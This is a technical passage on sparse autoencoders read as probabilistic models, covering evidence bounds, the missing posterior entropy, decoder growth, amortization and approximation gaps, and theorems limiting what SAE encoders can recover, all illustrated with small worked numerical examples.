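Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, use this property in a sparse-coding model with binary latents called BeFOND. Its q gives latent j a probability rⱼ of being on, and its decoder is linear with Gaussian noise. With equal noise variance s² in every input dimension, the negative ELBO contains the squared error at the average code and a variance term,

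$$\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_j r_j(1-r_j)\,\|D_j\|_2^2,$$

where Dⱼ is the j-th atom. The term disappears when every rⱼ is 0 or 1, and the bound stays finite. The latents of an ordinary SAE also carry magnitudes, and the infinite entropy comes from those.

### Why the decoder grows

The missing entropy can do harm because it differs between dictionaries. The table shows this for the one-latent model, with x fixed at 1 and different values of the decoder weight D.

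| D | Best code z\* | Highest log p(x,z) | log p(x) | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.923 | −1.458 | −2.168 | 0.196 |
| 1 | 0.990 | −0.030 | −1.419 | 0.0995 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.409 | −2.074 | 0.0333 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.460 | −3.227 | 0.0100 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.465 | −5.524 | 0.0010 |

The evidence peaks where D² + 0.01 = 1, so that the model's predicted variance equals the squared input. For a whole dataset, the average of x² replaces the 1. The maximized joint density instead keeps rising with D, because a larger weight lets a smaller code reconstruct the input, and the prior assigns higher density to smaller codes.

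The evidence falls for large D because the model spreads its probability over a very wide range of inputs, leaving little density near x = 1. The last column shows the same effect in the codes. When D = 100, only codes in a range about 0.001 wide explain the input, and the maximum of the joint density contains no information about that width.

An L1 penalty leads to the same runaway growth. Velychko, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Sparse Codes with Entropy-Based ELBOs*, note that MAP training of the standard sparse-coding model tends to make the dictionary's entries grow to infinity unless they are corrected by hand. The unit-length rule for atoms is such a correction. Besides fixing the scale, it partly substitutes for the entropy term.

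### What the early methods did about the volume

Olshausen and Field's method, which they applied to overcomplete dictionaries in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), used only the posterior maximum. Lewicki and Olshausen explain in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes* (1999) that this algorithm ignored the volume under the posterior. It therefore needed an extra step that rescaled the atoms until the coefficients had the variance set by the prior.

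Their alternative puts an estimate of the volume into the objective. It fits a Gaussian to the posterior at its mode, which gives

$$\log p(x)\approx\log p(x,z^*)+\frac{M}{2}\log 2\pi-\frac12\log\det H .$$

H is the curvature matrix of the negative log posterior at z\*. It equals DᵀD/s² plus the curvature of the negative log prior, so longer atoms raise the determinant and lower the estimate. In the one-latent example, H is 101 and the two extra terms add up to −1.389, which exactly cancels the joint density's overestimate. The formula is exact there only because that posterior is Gaussian.

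Following the gradient of this estimate changes the dictionary in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{s^2}\left(e\,z^{*\top}-DH^{-1}\right),\qquad e=x-Dz^*,$$

averaged over inputs. The first part is Olshausen and Field's learning rule. The second part comes from the volume and shrinks the atoms, which removes the need for rescaling. In the example with D = 10, the first part pushes D up with strength 0.001 and the second pulls it down with strength 0.1. The two balance at D = 0.995, the maximum of the evidence.

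Lewicki and Olshausen credit this Gaussian approximation to earlier work by Lewicki and Sejnowski. *Learning Overcomplete Representations* (Lewicki and Sejnowski, 2000) likewise treats the dictionary as part of a probability model of the data. Lewicki and Olshausen used a more stable form of the rule on 12 × 12 patches of natural images and learned dictionaries with up to twice as many atoms as pixels. They left the lengths of the atoms free, and the longest atoms represented the lowest spatial frequencies.

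The approximation is hard to use with the Laplace prior it was meant for, because the prior's log density has a kink at zero and no curvature elsewhere. Unless the kink is smoothed, H has no inverse when there are more atoms than input dimensions.

SAEs use the simpler method of controlling the atoms' lengths. An L1 SAE can fix each length at 1 or multiply each latent's penalty by the length of its atom. *Approximate inference* also mentions weight decay, a penalty on large dictionary entries. In a TopK SAE without a magnitude penalty, the atoms have no tendency to grow, because lengthening an atom and shrinking its latent in proportion leaves the loss unchanged. Fixing the length at 1 then only sets an otherwise arbitrary scale.

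Fixing the atoms' lengths does not replace the whole volume term, because the determinant also depends on the angles between them. Take two latents with standard Gaussian priors, unit-length atoms and s² = 0.01. The term −½ log det H is −4.62 if the atoms are at right angles and −3.83 if their cosine similarity is 0.9. This term in the evidence is therefore 0.79 nats higher for the overlapping pair, because more combinations of the two latents explain an input about equally well. The fit to the data can easily outweigh this difference, but the SAE loss leaves it out.

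L1 SAEs usually add a second restriction by using the same penalty weight λ, and therefore the same prior scale, for every latent. Velychko and colleagues show that restricting atoms to unit length loses no generality if each latent has its own prior scale, since a long atom with a standard prior and a unit atom with a wide prior describe the same data. But learning separate scales from the joint density would bring the divergence back. If a latent is zero on every input, its log prior density is −log(2b), which goes to infinity as its scale b goes to zero. This divergence is one reason people tune λ by hand.

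### When the loss is a bound after all

One simple model does turn a deterministic loss into an ELBO. Give every latent a standard Gaussian prior, let q be a Gaussian with mean μ(x) and the same fixed variance v in every coordinate, and keep the linear decoder. Averaging the squared error over q gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q\|x-Dz\|_2^2=\|x-D\mu\|_2^2+v\sum_{j=1}^{M}\|D_j\|_2^2 .$$

With unit-length atoms the last term is vM, the same for every input and every dictionary. The KL divergence from the prior is ½‖μ‖² plus a constant, so

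$$-\mathrm{ELBO}=\frac{1}{2s^2}\Big(\|x-D\mu\|_2^2+s^2\|\mu\|_2^2\Big)+\text{constant}.$$

An autoencoder that never draws a sample can therefore train on an exact evidence bound if its penalty is quadratic and its atoms have unit length. The encoder can be any function. The atoms need unit length because otherwise the term v‖Dⱼ‖² would have to stay in the loss, where it would penalize long atoms.

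The bound can still be loose. Suppose s² = 0.01 and the dictionary has twice as many atoms as input dimensions, spread evenly over all directions. Even with the best choice of v and μ, the ELBO is 1.96 nats per input dimension below log p(x), because the true posterior is wide in some directions and narrow in others.

This model is also of little use for finding features. Its best code is a linear function of x with hardly any exact zeros. Under a Gaussian prior, the evidence depends on the dictionary D only through DDᵀ, so the many sets of atoms with the same DDᵀ all give the same evidence.

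Replacing the Gaussian prior with a Laplace prior breaks the equivalence. The ELBO then contains the average of |z| under q, and this differs from |μ|. For a Gaussian with standard deviation τ, Velychko and colleagues give it as

$$\mathbb{E}_q|z|=\tau\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-\mu^2/2\tau^2}+\mu\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\tau\sqrt2}\right),$$

where erf is the error function. For |μ| much larger than τ this is close to |μ|, but at μ = 0 it is 0.80τ and its slope is zero. The L1 penalty produces exact zeros because of its sharp corner at zero, and averaging over q rounds the corner off. The two penalties thus disagree most near zero, where a sparse code has most of its entries.

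TopK selection breaks the equivalence if noise is added before the selection. Suppose k = 1, two latents have means 1.0 and 0.9, and each receives noise with standard deviation 0.1. TopK then selects the second latent in 24 per cent of draws, and the average error is no longer the error at the mean plus a constant. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) examines SAEs that add noise before selection. When the variance is fixed at 1, the released code never samples and the KL term reduces to ½‖μ‖², so the loss is that of a TopK SAE with a quadratic penalty. Baker and Li confirmed this by evaluating both losses with the same weights on the same batch, and the values agreed to within rounding error.

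The bound survives if the selection comes first. Take the TopK prior from the previous section, with its uniform active values capped at c. Let q choose the encoder's set with probability 1, which is harmless because the set is discrete, and spread each active value evenly over an interval of width w around the encoder's output. If these intervals stay between 0 and c and the atoms have unit length, then

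$$-\mathrm{ELBO}=\frac{\|x-Dz\|_2^2}{2s^2}+\frac{k\,w^2}{24s^2}+\log\binom{M}{k}+k\log\frac{c}{w}+\text{constant},$$

where z is the encoder's output. Only the first term depends on the encoder or the dictionary, so minimizing the plain TopK loss does maximize an evidence bound for this model. The construction fails for inputs with an active value below w/2, since part of the interval would then lie where the prior is zero. It also requires values for s, w and c, which the SAE does not provide. The loss can rank two encoders or two dictionaries under the bound, but it cannot give the bound's value.

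If the number of active latents varies from input to input, a similar calculation gives a fixed penalty for each active latent, which is the form of JumpReLU's penalty. An L1 loss penalizes only the size of the active values, so it matches a bound of this kind only if the prior's parameters happen to make the fixed penalty zero.

### Objectives that put something back

Velychko and colleagues keep the Laplace prior and restore the entropy. Their model has unit-length atoms, a prior scale bₕ for each latent and a learned noise variance, and q is a Gaussian whose variances are also learned. Setting the derivative of the ELBO with respect to the prior scales to zero makes each bₕ equal to the average of |zₕ| under q over the dataset. The noise variance becomes the average expected squared error per input dimension. At these values the ELBO reduces to three entropies:

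$$\mathrm{ELBO}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} H[q_n(z)]-H[p(z)]-H[p(x|z)] .$$

Substituting the formulas for the prior scales and the noise gives an objective that depends only on the dictionary and q and needs no sampling. Velychko and colleagues prove that this objective has the same stationary points as the ordinary ELBO and equals it at those points. At other points it is still the ELBO of some model, but that model's prior scales and noise change whenever q changes.

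An unused latent no longer makes the bound diverge. If its q is a Gaussian centred at zero for every input, the prior scale shrinks in proportion to the width of q. However narrow q becomes, the latent's KL term stays at 0.048 nats, the KL divergence between a Gaussian and the best-fitting Laplace distribution. The model also determines the weight of the sparsity term, so there is no λ to tune.

Velychko and colleagues tested MAP training by running Olshausen and Field's original code on natural image patches, normalizing the resulting atoms and then fitting only a Gaussian q to each patch. This dictionary reached an ELBO of 94.7, while dictionaries trained on the entropy objective reached 103.3, or 106.2 with a schedule that gave the sparsity term extra weight early in training. Velychko and colleagues attribute the lower ELBO to the hand-picked sparsity weight, but MAP training also lacks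 the entropy term, and its absence could equally explain the difference.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed description length as a criterion for SAEs in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024). Description length is the number of bits needed to transmit an activation by sending first its code and then the reconstruction error. Sending a code takes finitely many bits only if its values are rounded, which makes the code discrete. A point mass then gives a valid bound, so the total length is never below −log p(x) under the rounded model, apart from a constant for the precision of x. In the one-latent example with D = 1, rounding z to steps of 0.1 changes the log joint from −0.030 to about −2.33, which is below the log evidence of −1.42.

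The remaining 0.91 nats arise because several neighbouring codes would have served almost as well, and the message has to specify one of them exactly. Bits-back coding recovers these nats by letting the sender use a second message to choose among those codes, so that the receiver can decode the second message from the choice. On average, the amount recovered equals the entropy of q. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, explain that this makes the variational cost function a code length.

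For SAEs, description length restores terms that are constant during one training run but differ between runs. Specifying which 50 of 16,000 latents are active takes about 484 bits. Doubling the dictionary's width adds 50 bits, one for each active latent. The reconstruction loss of a TopK SAE leaves out these bits, so a wider SAE with a lower loss can still have a longer description and a worse bound.

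Ranzato and colleagues dropped the bound in 2007, in *A Unified Energy-Based Framework for Unsupervised Learning*. Their approach assigns each input an energy, a score that should be low for data and higher elsewhere. For an SAE the natural energy is the lowest loss that any code reaches. In the one-latent model it is

$$E(x)=\min_z\left[\frac{(x-Dz)^2}{0.02}+\frac{z^2}{2}\right]=\frac{x^2}{2(D^2+0.01)} .$$

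Raising D lowers this energy for all inputs, including those unlike the data. Dividing exp(−E(x)) by its integral over all x would penalize low energy everywhere, and in this Gaussian case it gives exactly p(x). For most models, the integral takes too much computation. Ranzato and colleagues proposed instead to limit the information a code can carry, so that only a small part of the input space can have low energy.

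Sparsity is such a limit, since k active atoms can reach only a k-dimensional set of inputs. Training on reconstruction error therefore need not produce a dictionary that reconstructs every input equally well. But sparsity does not recover the evidence. If active values have no cap, even a single atom reconstructs every point on an infinitely long ray, so the integral is infinite and the energy corresponds to no probability density.

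## Which part of the gap decomposition survives

The amortization gap carries over to SAEs, but the approximation gap does not. A single continuous code has an ELBO of minus infinity, which is infinitely far from log p(x). The amortization gap is the difference between two ELBOs, so for two single codes the infinite parts cancel, leaving the excess loss divided by twice the noise variance. The excess loss is the loss at the encoder's code minus the lowest loss any code achieves with the same dictionary.

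### Shrinking q to a point

The argument starts with distributions that have some width and then narrows them. Take the L1 model, with Gaussian noise of variance s² and a Laplace prior of scale b. Let q be a Gaussian centred at the encoder's code ẑ, with standard deviation τ in every coordinate, and let the family Q contain all Gaussians with that τ. Every member of Q has the same entropy H_τ, so the two gaps that Cremer and colleagues defined become

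$$\text{approximation gap}=\log p(x)-\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[\log p(x,z)]-H_\tau,$$

$$\text{amortization gap}=\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[\log p(x,z)]-\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x,z)].$$

As τ goes to zero, H_τ goes to minus infinity and the approximation gap grows without limit. The amortization gap does not contain H_τ. Its two averages approach the values of log p(x,z) at the two centres, and the centre of q\* approaches the MAP estimate z\*. With ℓ(z) for the SAE loss, the limit is

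$$\log p(x,z^*)-\log p(x,\hat z)=\frac{\ell(\hat z)-\ell(z^*)}{2s^2},\qquad \ell(z)=\|x-Dz\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

At a finite width, the gap differs from this limit by at most 0.80Mτ/b nats, because averaging over the Gaussian raises each |zⱼ| by at most 0.80τ. With 16,000 latents, τ must be less than about b/128,000 to guarantee an error below 0.1 nat.

For the limit to hold, the log density must be continuous in z, since otherwise the averages need not approach the values at the centres. Both terms must use the same dictionary, or their difference would also reflect the change of model. Each distribution in the family must also lie entirely where the prior density is positive. If codes cannot be negative, half of any Gaussian centred at zero lies where the prior density is zero, so both ELBOs are minus infinity at every τ and their difference is undefined. Uniform distributions that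 start at the code and extend upwards by a small width avoid this problem.

TopK violates the continuity condition because its prior allows only codes with k active latents, and a Gaussian of any width makes all M latents nonzero. The family from the previous section still works. Each member fixes the active set and spreads each active value over an interval of width w, so every member has entropy k log w. The amortization gap then equals the excess squared error divided by 2s² at any width that fits under the cap, without taking a limit. Finding the lowest loss is harder, because there are about 2⁴⁸⁴ ways to choose 50 latents out of 16,000. A practical search can miss the best set, so the measured excess loss is only a lower bound on the true excess.

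In a JumpReLU SAE the number of active latents varies, so the entropies no longer cancel. But if w is fixed, the fixed penalty per active latent from the previous section includes their difference, and the gap is again the excess loss divided by 2s².

Both gaps survive with discrete codes. In the earlier toy example, the best single value, z = 1, leaves an approximation gap of 0.288 nats. An encoder that outputs z = 0 adds an amortization gap of ln 3, or 1.099 nats, because the posterior odds in favour of z = 1 are three to one.

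### A two-atom example

Let the atoms be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the input x = (1, 0), and λ = 0.2. The best code is (0.9, 0). It has a squared error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18, so its loss is 0.19.

A tied encoder reuses the dictionary as its weights. Here it computes ReLU(Dᵀx − 0.1), which would give the best code if the atoms were at right angles. But x has a projection of 0.6 on the second atom, so the encoder outputs (0.9, 0.5). The reconstruction is (1.2, 0.4), and the loss is 0.20 + 0.28 = 0.48. The excess loss is therefore 0.29.

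With s² = 0.01, and therefore b = 0.1, the two gaps behave as follows when q narrows.

| Standard deviation τ | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortization gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.24 | 14.44 |
| 0.001 | 7.78 | 14.49 |
| 0.0001 | 12.38 | 14.50 |

Each tenfold narrowing adds about 4.6 nats to the approximation gap. The amortization gap settles at 0.29/0.02 = 14.5 nats.

If s² is 0.1 instead, with b = 1, the SAE loss is unchanged but the gap is 1.45 nats. An SAE does not fix s², so it does not determine which figure is right. Estimating s² from the reconstruction error doesn't determine this either, because the estimate depends on which code is used. The error per dimension is 0.1 at the encoder's code, which gives a gap of 1.45 nats, and 0.005 at the best code, which gives 29 nats.

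Excess loss still ranks encoders for a given dictionary and λ, because changing s² rescales all the gaps by the same factor. Unlike the VAE measurements, it cannot show what share of the inference gap comes from amortization, because an SAE's total inference gap is infinite.

The gap in this example comes from tying the encoder to the dictionary. The dictionary has two atoms in two dimensions, so it has an inverse, and an untied encoder could use that inverse as its weights. With the same threshold of 0.1, the untied encoder would output (0.9, 0), with zero excess loss. An overcomplete dictionary has no inverse, and O'Neill and colleagues' theorem addresses that case.

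### What SAE papers mean by the term

The term goes back at least to O'Neill and colleagues in work on SAEs. They took it from variational inference, citing *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Marino, Yue and Mandt, 2018), and defined it as the difference between the best code an SAE encoder can predict and the optimal code an unconstrained algorithm might find. "Optimal" could mean the code with the lowest loss, but their theorem is about recovering the true code. They also scored encoders by the correlation between inferred and true latents, after matching each learned latent to a true one.

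Correlation with the true code is a different kind of measure from the VAE's gap, which is defined without a true code. The VAE's standard of comparison is the best q, which usually spreads its probability over many codes. Correlation also ignores scale. An encoder that always outputs exactly twice the true code has a perfect correlation with it, even though its reconstructions are twice as long as they should be and its excess loss is large.

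*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* gives the formula for excess loss and calls it the amortization gap. Mencattini and colleagues credit this measure to O'Neill and colleagues, whose own measure can disagree with it. Excess loss is the closer of the two to the VAE's gap, because it is the limit derived above without the factor 1/(2s²).

Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, also compare the shared encoder with the optimum for each input. They attribute several defects of the learned latents to amortization, including latents that never activate and latents that activate on too many inputs. A large excess loss would not be enough to establish this causal claim about training, because excess loss is measured with the dictionary held fixed, and the defects could arise from the dictionary.

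### Low excess loss and correct codes

An encoder can have zero excess loss and still output the wrong code, even when the dictionary is right. Suppose we add a third atom, (0, 1), to the two-atom dictionary, and the true code has 0.6 on (1, 0) and 0.8 on (0, 1), with no noise. The input is then (0.6, 0.8), which is itself an atom. The lowest-loss code puts 0.9 on that atom and has a loss of 0.19, so an encoder with zero excess loss misses both true latents and activates one that should be off. The true code has a loss of 0.28 because its entries add up to 1.4, so an encoder that recovers it exactly has an excess loss of 0.09.

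Under stronger assumptions the two definitions agree. Suppose that the dictionary is the true one, there is no noise, and both the true code z and the encoder's code ẑ have at most k active latents. Suppose also that D preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of the squared length of every vector with up to 2k nonzero entries, where δ is below 1. The lowest squared error is then zero, and the encoder's excess squared error is

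$$\|x-D\hat z\|_2^2=\|D(z-\hat z)\|_2^2\ge(1-\delta)\,\|z-\hat z\|_2^2 .$$

A small excess loss then guarantees a nearly correct code. This is close to the compressed-sensing setting that O'Neill and colleagues use, so "optimal" and "correct" can mean the same thing there. The three-atom example fails the condition because three atoms in two dimensions are always linearly dependent.

An SAE trained on a language model has no such guarantee, because its dictionary is learned. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs with learned dictionaries on new combinations of features. The version of the abstract on Mila's page *Vitoria Barin Pacela* reports that the learned atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions. Replacing the encoder with FISTA, an iterative solver for the L1 problem, did not close the performance gap while the dictionary stayed the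 same, but using a good dictionary did.

The abstract in the conference proceedings emphasizes amortization more and reports that performance recovers as hybrid methods progressively undo it. The two accounts are compatible if undoing amortization during training also yields a better dictionary. Either way, the FISTA result is evidence that the codes can still be wrong after nearly all the excess loss has been removed.

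### Candidates for an approximation gap

The loss that remains at the best code measures how badly the dictionary fits the data. This is useful, but it is not the same as Cremer and colleagues' approximation gap, which does not measure the decoder's fit. If a VAE's decoder ignores z, its posterior equals its prior, so a factorized Gaussian matches it exactly and the approximation gap is zero, even if the model describes the images very badly. A poor decoder lowers log p(x) itself, and the inference gap is only the difference between log p(x) and the ELBO.

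A sparsity rule that does not suit the data is another candidate. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) describes SAEs as solutions to a bilevel problem, in which one optimization is nested inside another. The outer problem minimizes the usual training loss, and the inner problem describes the encoder. ReLU returns the nonnegative vector closest to the output of the linear map, and TopK returns the closest one with at most k positive entries. Each type of SAE therefore makes an assumption about how a network represents concepts, and switching types can reveal some concepts and hide others.

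In the probabilistic reading of an SAE, the sparsity rule is the prior, so changing it changes the posterior and the evidence, whereas a VAE researcher can enlarge the family Q without changing the posterior. The set of codes that the rule allows resembles Q only in that loosening the rule lowers the best loss. Comparing the loss under the rule with the best loss without any rule is trivial, because an overcomplete dictionary that spans the input space can reproduce every input exactly with a dense code, and the supposed gap would just be the reconstruction error.

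The closest match to the VAE's term arises when an encoder cannot output some codes that its prior allows. For example, a Laplace prior allows negative values, which a ReLU encoder cannot output. For x = (−1, 0) and the two-atom dictionary, the best signed code is (−0.9, 0), with a loss of 0.19, and the best nonnegative code is all zeros, with a loss of 1. The difference of 0.81, or 40.5 nats at s² = 0.01, comes from restricting the family while the model stays fixed. But it only compares two single codes, and each has an ELBO infinitely far below the evidence. The difference also disappears if the prior is exponential, which is the natural choice for a ReLU encoder.

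None of these candidates includes the width of the posterior, which a single code cannot represent. They need their own names, such as dictionary error and sparsity mismatch.

### Limits of the encoder and of its training

The split that *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* made for VAEs, between the limits of the encoder's architecture and the shortcomings of its training, works for SAEs without any probability model. Write E(θ) for the average loss over a dataset when the encoder has weights θ and the dictionary is fixed. Then

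$$E(\hat\theta)-\overline{\min_z \ell(z)}=\underbrace{E(\hat\theta)-\min_\theta E(\theta)}_{\text{optimization gap}}+\underbrace{\min_\theta E(\theta)-\overline{\min_z \ell(z)}}_{\text{limit of the architecture}},$$

where θ̂ stands for the weights that training found and the bar for an average over inputs.

If the encoder in the two-atom example stays tied but its shared threshold c can change, the loss for c below 0.6 is 3.2c² − 2.32c + 0.68. It is lowest at c = 0.3625, where it equals 0.2595. Using this threshold would therefore remove 0.2205 of the 0.29 excess loss, and the other 0.0695 would remain because the weights are tied.

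The split matters for choosing a remedy, because longer training can reduce only the optimization gap. It is harder to measure in a real SAE, where nobody knows the best encoder weights. Retraining the encoder with the dictionary frozen gives an upper bound on the part of the gap due to the architecture, namely the excess loss of the best encoder found. O'Neill and colleagues' wording covers only this architectural part, since it refers to the best code an encoder can predict, while the formula in Mencattini and colleagues' paper covers both parts.

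Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, worked out when an amortization gap can close completely. Suppose a separate optimization for each datapoint xₙ finds the parameters νₙ\*. The gap can close only if a single function f satisfies f(xₙ) = νₙ\* for every n and the network is flexible enough to represent f.

Whether an ideal function exists depends on the model. Margossian and Blei proved that one always exists if each observation depends only on its own latent variable and on parameters that all observations share. They also proved that, apart from special cases, no other class of models has this guarantee. In one linear example, the best mean for datapoint n is proportional to xₙ minus the average of the dataset. That average is the same for every datapoint, so a linear function with a constant variance is enough. In a hidden Markov model, where each latent variable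 depends on the one before it, an ideal function may not exist, whichever fixed part of the data it takes as input.

A standard SAE meets the existence condition. Codes are independent under its prior, and each activation depends only on its own code and the shared dictionary. Equal activations have the same set of best codes, so some function maps every activation to a best code. The excess loss must therefore come from the architecture or training.

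If the prior links neighbouring tokens or patches, the best code for a patch depends on other patches, so two identical patches in different images can have different best codes. An encoder that reads one patch at a time then cannot have zero excess loss on both. Spatial-SAE's encoder also reads the neighbouring patches, but a patch's influence can pass from neighbour to neighbour across the image, so an ideal encoder may have to read the whole image.

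Margossian and Blei tested how flexible an encoder must be to match separate optimization for each datapoint on training data. For a nonlinear model with 10,000 simulated observations, two hidden layers of four units each were enough. For a model of 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images, the encoder needed a width of 64. In a time series where each latent variable depends on the previous observation, a network given only the current observation fell short even at width 20, while one given both observations succeeded at width 4. The required size did not grow with the number of datapoints. However, some runs on the nonlinear model failed to converge within 20,000 steps, depending on the random seed, so a flexible encoder can still have a large optimization gap.

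*Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) describes an architecture that discards necessary information. A neural process predicts a function's values from n observed points, and its encoder averages a representation of those points. The covariance of the best approximate posterior depends on averages of products of features, which a plain average does not supply. The paper proves that the resulting gap shrinks as 1/n. When the encoder also averages the products, the gap shrinks roughly as 1/n². In experiments, the fitted exponents were −0.81 and −1.75, so both gaps shrank somewhat more slowly than the theory predicts, but the two rates were clearly different.

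Margossian and Blei suggest testing a trained encoder by running a few steps of separate optimization from its output and checking whether the result improves. If it does, the encoder may be too limited, or training may have stopped at a local optimum. If it doesn't, there may still be a gap, because a difficult optimization can take many steps to improve. This is a small concern for an L1 SAE because, with the dictionary fixed, the loss is a convex function of the code. Any local minimum is therefore global, and a standard solver will approach it. This isn't guaranteed for a TopK SAE.

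### VAE findings to test on SAEs

Excess loss is a real counterpart of the amortization gap, so findings about that gap in VAEs can be tested on SAEs. The simplest to test is the effect of encoder size. Cremer and colleagues found smaller amortization gaps with larger encoders, but their decoders changed at the same time. For an SAE, one can freeze the dictionary, train encoders of different sizes and compare their excess losses on the same activations.

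Another finding is that the decoder adapts to inference. Cremer and colleagues showed this for the family Q. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, extended the point to the encoder by writing VAE training as

$$\max_{\text{decoder}}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\log p(x)]-\min_{f}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(f(x)\,\|\,p(z|x))\big]\Big),$$

where f ranges over the functions that the encoder can represent. The second term penalizes decoders whose posteriors the encoder cannot match. SAE training has the same structure: the average loss is the average lowest loss for the dictionary plus the encoder's average excess loss. A dictionary with a worse lowest loss can therefore win if its best codes are easier to compute.

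An example with two inputs shows this. The inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) occur equally often, each is produced by one feature, and λ is still 0.2. The table gives average losses for the dictionary that contains both features and for one whose atoms are at right angles.

| Atoms | Best codes | Tied encoder, best threshold | Untied encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | 0.190 | 0.260 | 0.190 |
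| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

The true dictionary has the lower loss with the best codes or an untied encoder, but the right-angled dictionary has the lower loss with a tied encoder, even though it needs two latents to represent the feature (0.6, 0.8). Its excess loss is zero, so low excess loss after joint training can mean that the dictionary has adapted to a weak encoder. To detect this in real SAEs, one would train dictionaries with different encoders and compare them using the best codes for each.

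*From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* describes a way to keep encoder error out of a VAE's decoder. The encoder only proposes samples, and importance weights correct these samples before they are used to update the model. Rohleff and Schropp prove that their algorithm converges to stationary points of the likelihood regardless of how well the encoder is trained. The nearest equivalent for an SAE is to improve each code by separate optimization before updating the dictionary.

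A limited encoder can also help. Shu and colleagues argue that it regularizes a VAE because it has to treat similar inputs similarly. They tested this by adding noise to the encoder's input during training, which forces nearby images to have similar distributions over codes, and kept the decoder architecture the same. They chose datasets small enough for models to overfit. On test images, the log-likelihood improved by 0.5 nats on MNIST, 1.0 on Omniglot (handwritten characters) and 0.5 on Caltech 101 Silhouettes. The inference gap fell from 8.54 to 6.34 nats on MNIST and from 28.90 to 23.40 on Caltech, but rose slightly on Omniglot, from 12.03 to 12.56.

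Zhang, Hayes and Barber (*Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, 2022) found that most of a VAE's overfitting comes from the encoder. They trained a VAE on MNIST for 1,000 epochs, and its ELBO on test images got worse during training. They then froze the decoder and trained the encoder on the test images, to approximate the best q for each image. The ELBO on test images now hardly worsened, so the decoder had overfitted only slightly. A more flexible Q would not solve the problem, because it improves the fit to training images without making the encoder generalize. Training the encoder on an equal mix of real images and images generated by the decoder helped.

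That remedy would be hard to copy for an L1 SAE, since activations generated from a Laplace prior would look little like real ones. The problem may also be smaller for SAEs, because they often train on far more activations than these VAEs had images. Comparing excess loss on training and held-out activations, with the dictionary frozen, would show whether the encoder overfits. Testing for a regularizing effect requires retraining the dictionary as well. Since an SAE has no log p(x), that test would have to measure the held-out loss at the best codes or, on synthetic data, how well the SAE recovers the true dictionary.

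## What has been proved about sparse autoencoder encoders

Two theorems show that an SAE encoder's architecture limits its accuracy, however well the encoder is trained. O'Neill and colleagues proved that an SAE encoder cannot exactly recover every sparse code when there are more atoms than dimensions. Vafaii and colleagues proved that an encoder that computes each latent from one fixed projection of the input generally cannot give the exact posterior probability that the latent is active. Only the second theorem involves a posterior, and neither gives the size of the error on a real network's activations.

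### A rank argument

Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering a sparse vector from fewer linear measurements than it has entries. Recovery is possible if the vector is sparse enough and the measurement matrix has the restricted isometry property, which means that it nearly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors.

In Theorem 3.1 of their ICML 2025 paper, O'Neill and colleagues show that an SAE whose encoder is a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity must have a nonzero amortization gap, which here means that it gets some codes wrong. The theorem assumes noiseless activations x = Dz, where z contains the values of M sources (the true latents), at most k of which are active at once. It also assumes that the dictionary D has the restricted isometry property and that k log(M/k) ≤ d < M, where d is the dimension of x and k is at least 2. (The paper writes N, M and K for M, d and k.)

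The proof in the appendix uses a ReLU encoder without biases. For sources that cannot be negative, it comes down to a few lines. Let G = WₑD, so that the encoder's values before the ReLU, its pre-activations, are Gz. The entry Gᵢⱼ is the effect of source j on latent i. Now suppose that the encoder recovers every code. When only source 1 is active, with value a, latent 1 must output a, so G₁₁ = 1. When source 2 is also active, with value b, latent 1 must still output a:

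$$G_{11}a+G_{12}b=a\quad\Rightarrow\quad G_{12}=0 .$$

The same holds for every pair of sources, so G is the M × M identity matrix, which has rank M. But G first maps the code into d dimensions, so its rank is at most d, which is less than M. The encoder therefore cannot recover every code.

A ReLU encoder can fail even when the codes are recoverable in principle. For example, if the dictionary D consists of three unit atoms in a plane, 120 degrees apart, every point in the plane is a nonnegative combination of at most two atoms in exactly one way. An encoder with weights Dᵀ recovers the code when one source is active. For the code (1, 0, 0), the pre-activations are (1, −0.5, −0.5), and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero. For the code (1, 1, 0), each active source lowers the other's pre-activation by 0.5, so the encoder outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0). The ReLU removes interference only at inactive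 latents. Doubling the weights would correct the output for (1, 1, 0), but the output for (1, 0, 0) would become (2, 0, 0).

The argument holds for any scalar activation function, not just the ReLU, as long as each latent applies it to its own projection and the active values vary over an interval. If G₁₂ is not zero, we can raise z₁ slightly and adjust z₂ so that the projection for latent 1 stays the same. Latent 1 then has the same output for two different values of z₁, so the encoder can be correct only if G₁₂ is zero. A TopK encoder with k of at least 2 can choose the right latents, but it cannot give all of them the right values, because the values it keeps are still linear in x.

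The result depends on the values varying. If each source in the example could only be 0 or 1, a step function with its threshold at 0.25 would recover every code.

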